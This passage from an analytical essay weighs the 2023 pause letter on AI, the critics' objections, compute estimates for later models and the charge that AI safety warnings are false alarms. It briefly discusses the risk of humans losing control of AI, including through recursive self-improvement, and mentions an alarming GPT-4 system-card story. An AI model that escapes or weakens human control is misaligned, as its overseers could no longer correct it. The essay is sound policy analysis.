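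They also disputed the claim that AI was becoming human-competitive. They argued that GPT-4's high marks in exams for lawyers and doctors reveal little about how useful it is in those jobs, and that the Institute had accepted OpenAI's account at face value. This is a good objection to the evidence, because one of the two papers the Institute cited came from the company selling the model, but it does not show that the claim was false. Testing the claim would require giving the same real work to models and professionals and comparing the results.

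The Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQ that present harms such as discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power also deserved attention, and that nobody had to choose between the two sets of problems. That is fair, but it doesn't address Kapoor and Narayanan's other point, that a pause on new models does nothing about the ones already in use. The letter's requests for audits and liability rules address that point better than the pause does, because they could also apply to existing products.

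Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that containment, which had worked for nuclear weapons and human cloning, would fail for language models because these were cheap to build and getting cheaper. A model in the same class as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop. The Institute's policy paper partly answers this by noting that training the most advanced models took thousands of specialized chips and several months, so only a few companies could do it. A limit on the largest training runs would therefore slow the development of new models, though it would not recall existing ones. But it would do little to prevent new risks if Kapoor and Narayanan were right that models were no longer becoming more useful mainly by getting larger, and that these risks would come from connecting models to other software.

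Another objection came from researchers whose work the Institute had cited. The first of the 12 works listed in support of "extensive research" was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues about the harms of ever larger language models. The title refers to their view that such models string words together without understanding them. In a statement published on 31 March by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, the paper's authors rejected the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" as hype and fearmongering. Kahn reported that Bender also wrote that the risks they had described were "never" about AI being too powerful, but about the concentration of power, oppression, and damage to the supply of information and to the environment.

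The claim about research therefore fails for one of the 12 works, at least as a source on human-competitive AI. Several others, such as Russell's book *Human Compatible*, argue that very capable AI could be disastrous, but "shown" is too strong because they are mostly arguments about systems that did not yet exist. They are also not fully independent of the letter, since Russell helped with it and Max Tegmark, who wrote another of the books, is the Institute's president.

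The DAIR statement also objected to the letter's forecast that society must cope with disruptions "that AI will cause", because companies decide what to build and governments can stop them. It called for laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and to answer for what their products do. The disagreement is narrower than the tone suggests, since the letter also asked for liability, and the statement supported some of the letter's requests, such as marking synthetic media. Those requests also make the statement's claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms an overstatement.

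### Whether a pause could work

Andrew Ng, founder of the online school DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, discussed the letter online on 7 April in *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). Ng summarized their objections afterwards in a newsletter, *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023). They thought the fears in the letter were unrealistic. They argued that laboratories would pause only if governments made them, which would harm innovation and competition. They also argued that a pause would delay useful products and achieve little, because AGI was still decades away.

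The last objection depends on how far away AGI was. If it was 50 years away, six months was 1% of the time left to prepare, but if it was five years away, six months was 10%. Ng and LeCun gave more specific forecasts than the Institute. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng spoke of another 30 or 50 years, and LeCun had no doubt that machines would match human intelligence within the next few decades, though not soon. He argued that designing safety measures before anybody had a blueprint for such a system was like designing seatbelts before the car. Their forecasts could turn out to be wrong, whereas the Institute committed itself to very little by saying "sooner than many expected". But their timeline does not answer the letter's concerns about propaganda and jobs, which don't depend on AGI.

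The objection that laboratories would not stop voluntarily proved right. On 30 May the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) reported "no hint of a pause". The Institute had foreseen this difficulty, believing that the companies would like to pause but feared falling behind, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure on each. Benjamin Kuipers, one of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, described the same problem but thought a pause unlikely because the companies didn't trust one another. That is an argument for the letter's fallback, a government moratorium. Ng objected that governments should not halt technologies they do not understand, and LeCun said that they should regulate products, not research.

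LeCun's distinction is hard to apply to GPT-4. In the same discussion, he said that OpenAI had stopped doing open research and was developing products. By his account, then, a pause on GPT-4's successor would have restricted product development, which he was willing to regulate when public safety was at stake. The letter also did not ask for a pause on AI research in general. His remaining objection is that governments should wait until a company offers a product to the public rather than step in during training. The Institute wanted them to act at both stages.

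Both sides also appealed to history. LeCun compared the letter's supporters to the Catholic Church resisting the printing press, and said that banning it had made the Ottoman Empire an intellectual backwater. The Institute pointed to human cloning and to a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where scientists who had halted some experiments with recombined DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Ng approved of the Asilomar rules because a laboratory-made virus could realistically escape and infect people, but he saw no realistic way for an AI system to escape human control. These precedents could not settle the dispute because both sides accepted caution where disaster was plausible, but disagreed about whether AI could plausibly cause one.

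### What evidence would justify a pause

In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI working on AI safety, asked the signatories for a clearer argument, though he did not dismiss the danger. He asked whether their reasoning would have stopped any new technology, why they chose six months, how anyone would know when it was safe to resume, and how people who had mocked GPT as unimpressive could now call it dangerous.

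The Institute's best answer to the first question was its list of technologies that society had paused, which shows that people can be selective but not that AI belongs on the list. A colleague of Aaronson's who had signed the letter gave a practical reason for choosing six months. Academics had written papers on the safety of ChatGPT that became obsolete when GPT-4 was released a few months later. Aaronson joked that six months was enough time to get papers into conferences, but if each new model arrives before anyone has finished studying the last, outside researchers will always be behind. The third question is the hardest for the Institute, because it had set a very strict standard for resuming without describing a test for whether it had been met.

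The fourth question has a better answer than Aaronson allowed. He reasoned that if GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, a smarter GPT-5 should be safer. But CNET's errors reached readers because the text was good enough to publish. A better model might make fewer mistakes and still do more harm if people checked its work less carefully. This argument helps signatories who worried about unreliable software more than it helps the Institute, whose letter is mainly about systems becoming too powerful.

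Aaronson also could not see why a story in which GPT-5 leads to everyone's death was 1,000 times more likely than one in which it saves the world. A commenter on his post replied that even odds would be enough to justify stopping. This is a fair point because a six-month pause would only delay the good outcome, while extinction would be permanent. But it supports the letter only if the pause would have made extinction less likely, and Aaronson had no reason to assume that it would.

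Unlike the Institute, Aaronson said what evidence would change his mind. He said one "actual major human tragedy" caused by a generative AI model might be enough to make him support a pause. LeCun gave a similar condition when an audience member asked what would justify a pause. If a small trial of a product revealed real harm, he said, the company should stop releasing it, but nobody should ban AI research as a result.

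Their conditions are observable, but they work only for some kinds of harm. Another commenter on Aaronson's post, Alexis Hunt, expected AI to do its damage as "a lot of statistics", meaning many small harms that nobody could trace to a single model, so no tragedy would ever trigger a pause. Waiting for visible harm is also useless against a disaster that has no smaller version beforehand. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist who signed the letter, feared such a disaster and told Struckman and Kupiec that there might be "only one shot at getting something right". In that case, the evidence that Aaronson and LeCun were waiting for would come too late. Waiting for an accident would have been a reasonable policy if early models caused small ones first.

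## What has happened to the pause letter's checkable claims

No laboratory paused. When the six months ended on 22 September 2023, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead". Gizmodo (2023) wrote a few weeks later that the supposed pause had been "more like a firing gun". The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its *Statement* (2026) of 8 June that its 2023 call "was not heeded".

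No pause took place, so the Institute cannot show that laboratories would have agreed on safety rules in those six months, and Andrew Ng cannot show that stopping would have damaged innovation. Outsiders can still work out which training runs a pause would have interrupted and compare the Institute's factual claims with later events.

### What OpenAI was training in 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the letter at an MIT event in April 2023. He said an earlier version had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, and added, "We are not and won't for some time" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In May he told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to start training it within the next six months, and in June he said the company was "nowhere close" and still needed new ideas, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

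Altman had an obvious reason to play down the need for a pause, but OpenAI's later announcements fit his account. On 28 May 2024, 14 months after the letter, OpenAI (2024) announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model".

If Altman described the draft correctly, the Institute had removed the claim that was easiest to refute, that OpenAI was training GPT-5. The mistake was understandable, since Morgan Stanley analysts had concluded in February from Nvidia's sales of graphics processors that GPT-5 was in training. The published text mentions only a race, which is much harder to disprove than a claim about one company and one model.

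OpenAI began developing a model codenamed Arrakis in late 2022 and started training it in the spring of 2023. Arrakis was supposed to match GPT-4 but run more cheaply. The developers soon found that it was not good enough and spent a month trying to fix it before managers canceled the project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled Arrakis, its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model*, which relied on Victor and Holmes's *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback*. Because a model designed to match GPT-4 was not "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI could have trained Arrakis and still kept to the pause.

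Altman also complained that the letter left out the safety problems of what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. The Decoder suggested he meant plugins, which let the model browse the web, run code and use other companies' services. OpenAI was developing these products during the six months, and a pause on training would not have affected them.

### The one run that a pause might have stopped

Google was training a new model, Gemini, in May 2023. AIwire (2023) reported that chief executive Sundar Pichai said at the company's developer conference that month that Gemini was still in training and would come in several sizes. He did not say which size was being trained. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of large training runs, lists 6 December 2023 as the date Google announced the largest, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Google released it to users in February 2024.

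Whether Ultra was more powerful than GPT-4 depends on the measure. The Institute had suggested total training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Most developers keep this figure secret, so the research group Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware used and the length of training, or from a model's test scores.

| Model | Released | Estimated training computation (10^25 FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Epoch AI's label for its estimate |
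|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 | 1 | Low precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | February 2024 | 5.0 | 2.4 | Low precision |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | 1.6 | 0.8 | Low precision |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 3.8 | 1.8 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 | 1.8 | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 | 3 | Low precision |
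| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 46 | 22 | High precision |

The estimate for GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, is 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 5% more than GPT-4's, but these estimates are too imprecise for that difference to mean anything. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring training computation from benchmark scores, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is more than GPT-4o's apparent lead over GPT-4. Gemini Ultra is the first model that probably used substantially more computation than GPT-4, and Grok-3, released almost two years after the letter, is the first that certainly did. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) still listed no model that its researchers believed had passed 10^26 FLOP, about five times their figure for GPT-4.

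A limit on computation would also not have covered some of the models that caught up with GPT-4. The startup Inflection claimed in March 2024 that its new model approached GPT-4's performance with 40% of the computation. Willison (2024) counted it among four rivals in GPT-4's class, "up from zero contenders just a month ago". His list included Google's Gemini 1.5 but not the earlier Gemini Ultra. This is one blogger's opinion, but if he was right, the only training run a pause would probably have stopped, Ultra's, did not produce a better model than GPT-4.

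### What six months would have changed

If Google had complied, it might have released Gemini Ultra in about August 2024 instead of February. OpenAI would have lost nothing, because it was not training a successor. The pause would therefore have been a small sacrifice for the two leading laboratories, and it would have prevented very little.

The Institute could not have known in March that GPT-5 was not in training. If it had been, as the Institute apparently believed, a pause would have interrupted the most important training run in the industry. The request was therefore more reasonable at the time than it looks now. But once Altman had replied, the Institute needed either evidence that he was wrong or a reason to stop runs that had not begun.

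In its policy paper, the Institute called for training to stop until systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt, a standard nobody has met. A pause on those terms might have blocked Grok-3 and most later leading models, with far larger benefits and harms than a six-month pause. Nothing that happened in the six months helps to estimate them.

Events offer some indirect evidence about whether a pause would have been useful. The Institute hoped above all that companies would use it to agree on safer practices. The White House got the leading companies to make voluntary safety commitments that summer without a pause, but Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, told Axios that these were "not nearly up to the task". Governments took longer to act. President Biden's executive order on AI came in October 2023, the first international safety summit in November, and the European Parliament's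 vote for the EU's AI Act in March 2024. A pause that began with the letter and lasted exactly six months would have ended before any of them. This supports the Institute's admission that the government measures it wanted would take more than six months, although lawmakers might have moved faster, or slower, if the laboratories had stopped.

The Institute also argued in its FAQ that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. The record partly supports this. OpenAI went 14 months without training a successor to GPT-4, and rivals took about a year after GPT-4's release to match it. Of the four rivals Willison listed, one, Mistral, was French, and none was Chinese. A six-month pause would probably not have ended OpenAI's lead, but a year-long one might have.

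Nobody paused, so a pause cannot have prevented a catastrophe. Civilization's survival since 2023 is therefore evidence about the danger, unlike the lack of major computer failures on January 1, 2000, which may have been due to the repairs made beforehand. The Institute did not say how likely it thought a catastrophe was, and survival is strong evidence against awarning that one was likely by now but very weak evidence against a warning of a 1% chance.

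### What the Institute said afterwards

As the six months ended, Aguirre complained that companies acknowledged a pause might be needed but were "unable or unwilling" to say when or how they might slow down. He added in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that the letter "wasn't just a warning; it proposed policies". By then he was telling Axios that the British summit was the best hope for "slowing down" AI, a vaguer aim than his original one.

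Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, went further. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal had been to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down, and he was overwhelmed by how well that had worked. He may have lowered his stated aim after the letter failed to bring about a pause, since the Institute's own FAQ had described a pause by the companies as its central hope. But the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed that spring had not expected a pause either, so Tegmark may have been describing his real view.

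Reid Hoffman, who co-founded another AI company, disagreed that the publicity had helped. He told Axios that the letter's organizers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Neither he nor Tegmark offered a way to measure the publicity's effect.

Tegmark told Albergotti that forecasts on Metaculus then put the arrival of AGI in 2026 and superintelligence within a year after that. He said he was humble about the timing, but also that it was "quite likely that we're very close". Citing Metaculus committed him to less than making his own forecast would have, but it gave critics far more to check than the letter's "eventually".

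On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not slowed down: "if anything they have sped up". He welcomed the new laws and the summit but thought the technology had advanced faster than the regulation. The same day, the Future of Life Institute told its followers that far more had happened in the year "than we could have predicted".

### Whether AI was becoming competitive with people

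The Institute wrote in the letter that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". Nine days later, its FAQ described them as "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks", a much stronger claim. In the spring of 2023, the evidence for either claim was mostly exam scores. More than half of CNET's automated articles contained errors, which was evidence against both claims for ordinary office work.

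By 2026 the evidence included AI-assisted work that specialists were willing to put their names to. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the share of new mathematics papers whose authors acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Some of the increase may reflect greater willingness to admit to using AI, and many acknowledgments may cover only editing or checking. But in 6% of the papers, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, which very few people can make.

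The letter's more modest claim, that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, was defensible in 2023, and later progress has supported it. The FAQ's version was premature, but by 2026 it was much easier to defend. Neither document says whether "general tasks" means many separate tasks or whole jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection, that doing well on a profession's exam is different from doing the profession's work, still applies to any claim about whole jobs.

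### Whether there was an out-of-control race

The Institute claimed that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to develop and deploy ever more powerful systems. In March 2023 this was truer of deployment than of development. OpenAI was adding plugins to a model it had finished and releasing cheaper versions of it, while Google was trying to catch up. Altman told the MIT audience that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that developers would improve models in other ways, as BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) reported.

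The development race was clear two years later. Epoch AI knew of 32 models of roughly GPT-3's scale or larger by 2022 and 127 by October 2024, with another 94 probable. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled between GPT-4's release and February 2026, according to a headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is growth of about 60% a year, though much of the money pays for running models and experiments rather than larger training runs.

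Developers' public positions also changed. Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI was in no hurry to train GPT-5. Fortune (2025) reported that he returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing about beating China in AI, where he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not leave American efforts "slowed down". In 2023, Tegmark had called the Chinese threat "overhyped", arguing that lobbyists used it to block regulation and that China had been stricter than America with its technology companies. Aguirre made a related point to Axios, citing China's approval process for chatbots as proof that governments could slow releases.

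The disputed part of the letter's claim about a race is "out of control." OpenAI's 14 months without a new frontier run don't refute it, since Altman gave technical reasons for the delay as well as mentioning safety audits. A better test is whether a company would hold back for safety while its rivals continued, or whether rivals would agree on a limit. No such agreement followed the letter. In June 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, urged developers to consider slowing down or pausing, which suggests that it also doubted the race would stop by itself. The claim that there was a race was partly true in 2023 and became plainly true later, but people still reasonably disagree about whether anyone can control it.

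### Whether developers could predict and control their systems

The claim that not even the creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control" their systems has held up best. Arrakis is a good test of prediction because OpenAI had a strong incentive to predict its performance correctly. Its engineers intended the model to match GPT-4 and discovered that it would fall short only after they had started training it. GPT-4.5 used about three times as much computation as GPT-4, but many people found it disappointing when it came out, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Aguirre had written a year earlier that developers know only that the next generation's capabilities "will be greater", but these two cases suggest that they cannot always be sure even of that.

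In both surprises, however, the model was weaker than expected, which is less worrying than a model having an unexpected dangerous skill. These surprises confirm the literal claim about prediction but don't show that the danger was as great as the Institute implied.

On control, Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, wrote in September 2023 that nobody had found a way to stop language models making things up or to guarantee that they would behave ethically. Two years later, researchers found apparently invented claims in 41% of the American newspaper articles that a detector had labeled fully machine-written, so the first problem remained. Developers do have some control. For instance, ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister. But the Institute had written that nobody could "reliably" control these systems, and a system that usually obeys its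 rules is not reliably controlled.

In June 2026, Anthropic raised a more serious concern than invented facts. It warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, might increase the "risks of humans losing control". This warning about the future does not show that anyone had already lost control, but it does show that a leading developer no longer regarded the letter's fourth question as science fiction. Such warnings may also make a company's products sound impressive, but a company that wanted only publicity would hardly need to suggest slowing down its own industry.

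This claim in the letter was true in 2023 and still true in 2026. The part about understanding is the hardest to score because people haven't agreed on how much of a system's behavior its makers must be able to explain.

### Jobs

The letter's question about automating away all the jobs was not a forecast, and its remark about economic disruption had no deadline, but critics have judged both against employment data anyway. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) points out that American unemployment was only 4.3% in June 2026 and that the latest three jobs reports had shown significant growth. It also says that most people who used to predict extinction now predict the end of work instead. That is not true of the Institute, which wrote the same week that a runaway to superintelligence "could threaten our shared human future".

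The unemployment figure is good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment by mid-2026, but it is not enough to settle whether AI is already disrupting work, because it is poor evidence about particular groups. Suppose an occupation employing 2% of workers lost a tenth of its jobs, and half the people affected found other work. Unemployment would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to notice among its usual movements. A better test would compare hiring and pay in the occupations most exposed to AI with those in similar but less exposed occupations. It would also separate new recruits from established staff, since employers can stop hiring without dismissing anyone.

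Even large job losses would add little support to the case for the pause. OpenAI's study of labor market effects, which the Institute cited, covered language models with access to other software. Companies kept building that kind of product from GPT-4, and the Institute had explicitly excluded systems already on the market from its request.

### Whether the control claim justifies the pause

If developers could not reliably control their systems, the Institute had good reason to want something done. Whether halting larger training runs was the right response depends on where the danger lay. Anyone who feared that the next model might suddenly be much more capable had reason to stop the training itself, because testing a finished model might come too late. When Albergotti raised this problem, Tegmark compared AI to research on dangerous viruses, which governments restrict in the laboratory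 and not just when a product goes on sale.

The requested pause applied to training, which was the wrong stage for preventing dangers that came from releasing unreliable software to millions of people. GPT-4 was already public, and developers were connecting it to the web and to other programs. OpenAI had waited six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it, the same length as the pause the Institute wanted before further training. A rule requiring such a delay before release, with outside testing, would have covered GPT-4's successors and the products built on them, whatever their size. The letter's requests for audits and certification are closer to such a rule than the pause is.

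The true claim about control therefore supports caution in general more than it supports the pause the Institute chose. To justify the pause by the action threshold, the Institute also needed to show that six months without larger training runs would reduce the danger enough to outweigh the pause's drawbacks. It offered a hope that companies would cooperate, which remains untested because they never stopped.

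## How both came to be called false alarms, and whether the charge holds

Nobody can rerun 2019 without the delay or 2023 with a pause, so we have no result that settles whether either call for caution was right. Critics have called both failures anyway. They include people who want less regulation of AI and people who want less AI, but they agree that those who warn about AI keep turning out to be wrong.

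### Who made the charge

Grady and Castro made an early version of the charge in May 2023, about two months after the pause letter. Their paper for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, was titled *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*. It argued that fears of new technology follow a "tech panic cycle". At first few people know about the technology. Then activists, journalists and politicians spread alarm until it peaks. The fears fade as the public gets used to the technology, and finally everyone moves on to the next panic. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage, "Rising Panic", and called the letter's signatories alarmists. The six-month pause proposed in the letter would still have had four months left, so they could only forecast that the warning would fail.

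On 6 June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay telling people to stop "freaking out" about AI (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). Andreessen (2023) objected that nobody could test the claim that AI might kill everyone, which is almost the reverse of the usual complaint that such warnings were false alarms.

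At the DealBook Summit in December 2024, the technology columnist Kevin Roose, who was moderating a panel, said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" (The New York Times, 2024). He said companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world, and people were starting to discount the predictions. This describes how audiences had reacted, which is a milder charge than saying the advocates had been refuted. Sarah Guo, an investor on the panel, said that people had once thought the same of "everything from trains to electricity".

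In April 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson wrote in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that OpenAI eventually distributed GPT-2 "and nothing happened" except that people became more curious about the company's work. In October 2026, Jones (2026), an opponent of the industry, listed warnings about jobs, extinction and loss of control in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign Pull the Plug, and concluded, "None of that has come to pass."

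The GPT-2 story does not always lead to that conclusion. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* opened with it in June 2026, recalling that Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, had said the world needed time to prepare. Amodei now runs Anthropic, and the article advised readers to take his new warnings seriously.

### Where a request becomes a prediction

Few critics write the whole argument out. Put in order, it has five steps:

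1. OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute warned of harm from AI.
2. They thereby predicted that the harm would follow if OpenAI released GPT-2, or if laboratories went on training larger models.
3. OpenAI released GPT-2, and in 2023 six months passed without a pause.
4. The harm did not follow.
5. Both predictions were false, so people should discount the next warning.

Step 2 turns a request into a prediction. For GPT-2 this happened mostly in headlines, and the change lasted. Shibuya (2022), in *GPT-2*, a tutorial for programmers, stated that OpenAI had deemed the model "too dangerous to release" and offered as proof a passage from the 2019 announcement that mentions only "concerns about malicious applications" and an experiment. Olson repeated the stronger version more than three years later. Readers who start from that version will naturally take an uneventful release as a refutation.

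In the letter, the Institute asked for a six-month pause so that companies could agree on safety rules, but a reader can easily mistake the six months for a prediction of when the danger would arrive.

Step 4 is more accurate about GPT-2 than about language models in general. Nobody has documented serious abuse of GPT-2, but all four kinds of misuse on OpenAI's list have occurred with later models. Jack Clark conceded that he had expected them sooner. For the letter, step 4 is true only of a harm that the letter gave no date for.

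Even where the first four steps hold, the fifth needs more support, since judging a warner more harshly only because the predicted harm did not occur is outcome bias.

### What earlier panics can tell us

Critics also argue for step 5 without relying on what OpenAI or the Institute wrote. They say people have panicked about technology many times and been wrong, so they are probably wrong again. Grady and Castro drew on printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures. Nineteenth-century American newspapers blamed cheap novels for suicides and murders, and in 1927 a physician at Heidelberg blamed jazz for tooth decay.

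The strength of this argument depends on how its examples were chosen. The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, why the archive of panics that Andreessen cited left those predictions out. A collection of false alarms can show that they are common, but not what share of all alarms they make up.

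If the sample were fair, a simple rule from the mathematician Laplace would estimate the chance that the next alarm is genuine as 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* alarms that all proved false. That chance is 20% after three false alarms, about 8% after ten and about 1% after a hundred. Even after ten, the risk would be well above the level that justifies many easy precautions.

The earlier fears were also of a different kind. An AI safety advocate who checked Guo's examples in January 2025 found that Victorian doctors had worried that the speed and jolting of trains caused madness, and that New Yorkers had demanded buried wires after a wire killed a lineman in 1889. The advocate found nobody who had argued that either technology would end the world. The closest case was a 2008 lawsuit claiming that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth,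 a claim physicists firmly rejected. With AI, some of the field's leading researchers are worried. They may be wrong, but their concern makes the history of railways a poor guide to whether the fears about AI are justified.

Grady and Castro conceded that fears that never came true may still have concerned real risks that society adapted to, which further damages the argument. In one of their own examples, American musicians feared that records would destroy their livelihoods, and in 1942 their union stopped its members from recording until it won royalties. Live music survived, but because the musicians had also won a remedy, its survival doesn't prove that they had nothing to fear.

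The cycle is hard to test. Fading fears would fit it, but so would persistent ones, because Grady and Castro gave no dates for the stages and AI could still be in an earlier one. They nevertheless advised governments to "hit pause" on laws aimed at generative AI until the last stage. That advice is also precautionary, and it has no end date.

### Whether a warning can be both untestable and refuted

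Andreessen asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He said the main reply he got was "You can't prove it won't happen!" He linked to coverage of the pause letter, so he evidently counted it among the calls he was criticizing.

His charge and Olson's cannot both apply to the same statement, because events cannot refute a claim that no observation could count against. A critic therefore cannot consistently say both that OpenAI's warning was too vague to test and that the release proved it wrong.

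For the most part, though, the critics have different statements in mind.

| Critic | Statement under attack | Charge | What the two texts contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | AI will decide to kill humanity | Untestable | The Institute asked whether we should risk losing control of civilization |
| Roose | AI systems will end the world | Losing credibility as each release passes quietly | No such prediction in either |
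| Olson | GPT-2 is too dangerous to release | Refuted | OpenAI had "concerns" and was not sure of its decision |
| Jones | AI will take our jobs and escape our control | Not borne out | The Institute asked about both and gave no date |

Both charges could be fair to AI safety advocates as a group, if some made vague claims and others made claims that failed. But the two can't be combined against the GPT-2 announcement or the pause letter. The charge of vagueness is largely right for both texts, since they gave no dates or odds for the possible misuses in the announcement or the fears in the letter. The charge of failed claims doesn't hold, because neither text contains the refuted statements.

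A critic could combine the charges by saying that warners imply an imminent disaster while they are seeking action, and later insist that they only meant it was possible. Comparing what they wrote before and after would test this. OpenAI does well, because it admitted its doubts in the original announcement. The Institute does less well. Three weeks after the letter, it called substantial harm "likely" in the near term in a policy paper. By the autumn, Max Tegmark was describing the aim as making it respectable to talk about slowing down, which didn't deny the earlier claim but shifted the emphasis to something nobody could refute.

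Failing Andreessen's test doesn't make a statement false, either, as the later cases of impersonation with language models show.

Andreessen's essay has the same weakness. He called the fear of killer AI a "category error" because software is mathematics and cannot want anything. If a system did resist its operators, he could still say that it was only mathematics, so it is hard to see what would change his mind. He also promised that productivity growth would "accelerate dramatically", without saying when. This does not excuse the letter. His third question, how we would know we were entering a danger zone, remains a good one, and neither OpenAI in 2019 nor the Institute in 2023 answered it.

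### What the critics get right

The claim that neither text was a prediction can be overstated, because anyone who acts on a concern presumably thinks the risk is high enough to justify acting. Critics can fairly say that OpenAI's decision implied an estimate of the risk and that OpenAI should have stated it.

Leaving out a probability also protected OpenAI from being wrong. Forecasters often score a probability by squaring its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 10% warning loses 0.01 points if nothing happens and 0.81 if the harm occurs. For a 90% warning, the figures are reversed. Someone who writes only that harm "could" occur loses nothing either way and can claim foresight if it does. If audiences reward that, careful forecasters will look worse than vague ones.

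Some advocates defend leaving out their doubts. When the advocate who had checked Guo's examples urged others to emphasize their uncertainty, one commenter replied that hedged language would never win urgent political action. The commenter thought overconfidence hurts credibility mainly with technical people, who now matter less than the general public and policymakers. This is roughly what critics suspect advocates of doing. It is one person's opinion, but a reader who knows that some advocates think this way has reason to discount their confident statements.

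Some proposals for regulation also look badly calibrated. In a 2023 report, The Future Society, a nonprofit, said that general-purpose AI models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. It wanted developers to halt or withdraw any such model that they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". GPT-4 is estimated to have been trained with about 200 times as many operations as the bottom of that range, and Meta had already published Llama 2-70B, which was also trained with more than that minimum.

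People can propose a threshold without predicting that models above it will cause harm, just as a city can require elevator inspections without predicting that uninspected elevators will fall. Many of the thresholds that critics mock would have triggered audits or legal liability rather than a ban. Still, a rule that catches many harmless models has a downside, and people who propose one should expect others to count the false positives. This also applies to the letter's own threshold, GPT-4, which one model had exceeded by an estimated factor of 22 within two years. No disaster followed, which counts somewhat against placing the threshold there, but not much, since the Institute had never said that crossing it would probably be catastrophic.

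### The publicity argument

Critics also say that developers profit from fear. Olson noted that research since the 1940s has found arguments more persuasive when speakers admit their weaknesses, especially to skeptical audiences. Andreessen repeated John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the atomic bomb, that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". He also divided supporters of regulation into sincere "Baptists" and self-interested "Bootleggers", after the two groups that gained from America's ban on alcohol. His bootleggers are company heads who want rules that would keep out smaller rivals.

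*The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter from Andrew Ng's school DeepLearning.AI, argues that some people begin with mild statements, receive attention or praise for them, and grow more alarmist over time. On this account, warnings can become exaggerated without anyone lying.

The most specific evidence concerns GPT-4. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examined the author Yuval Noah Harari's alarming story about the model. His version nearly matches the one in OpenAI's system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's training and failures. OpenAI had left out the testers' prompts and interventions. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, and Quanta Magazine suggested that a frightening one may be "the best advertising money can't buy". The omission matters more than a guess about motives because anyone with the full record can check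 it. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI described GPT-2's blunders in its announcement, although it chose the best of several samples.

This argument is harder to apply to the pause letter, because the Institute had no model to sell. Grady and Castro pointed instead to Elon Musk, who signed it and within a month had set up a rival laboratory. They suspected he wanted to slow the competition. That may be true of Musk, but it is weak evidence of why thousands of others signed.

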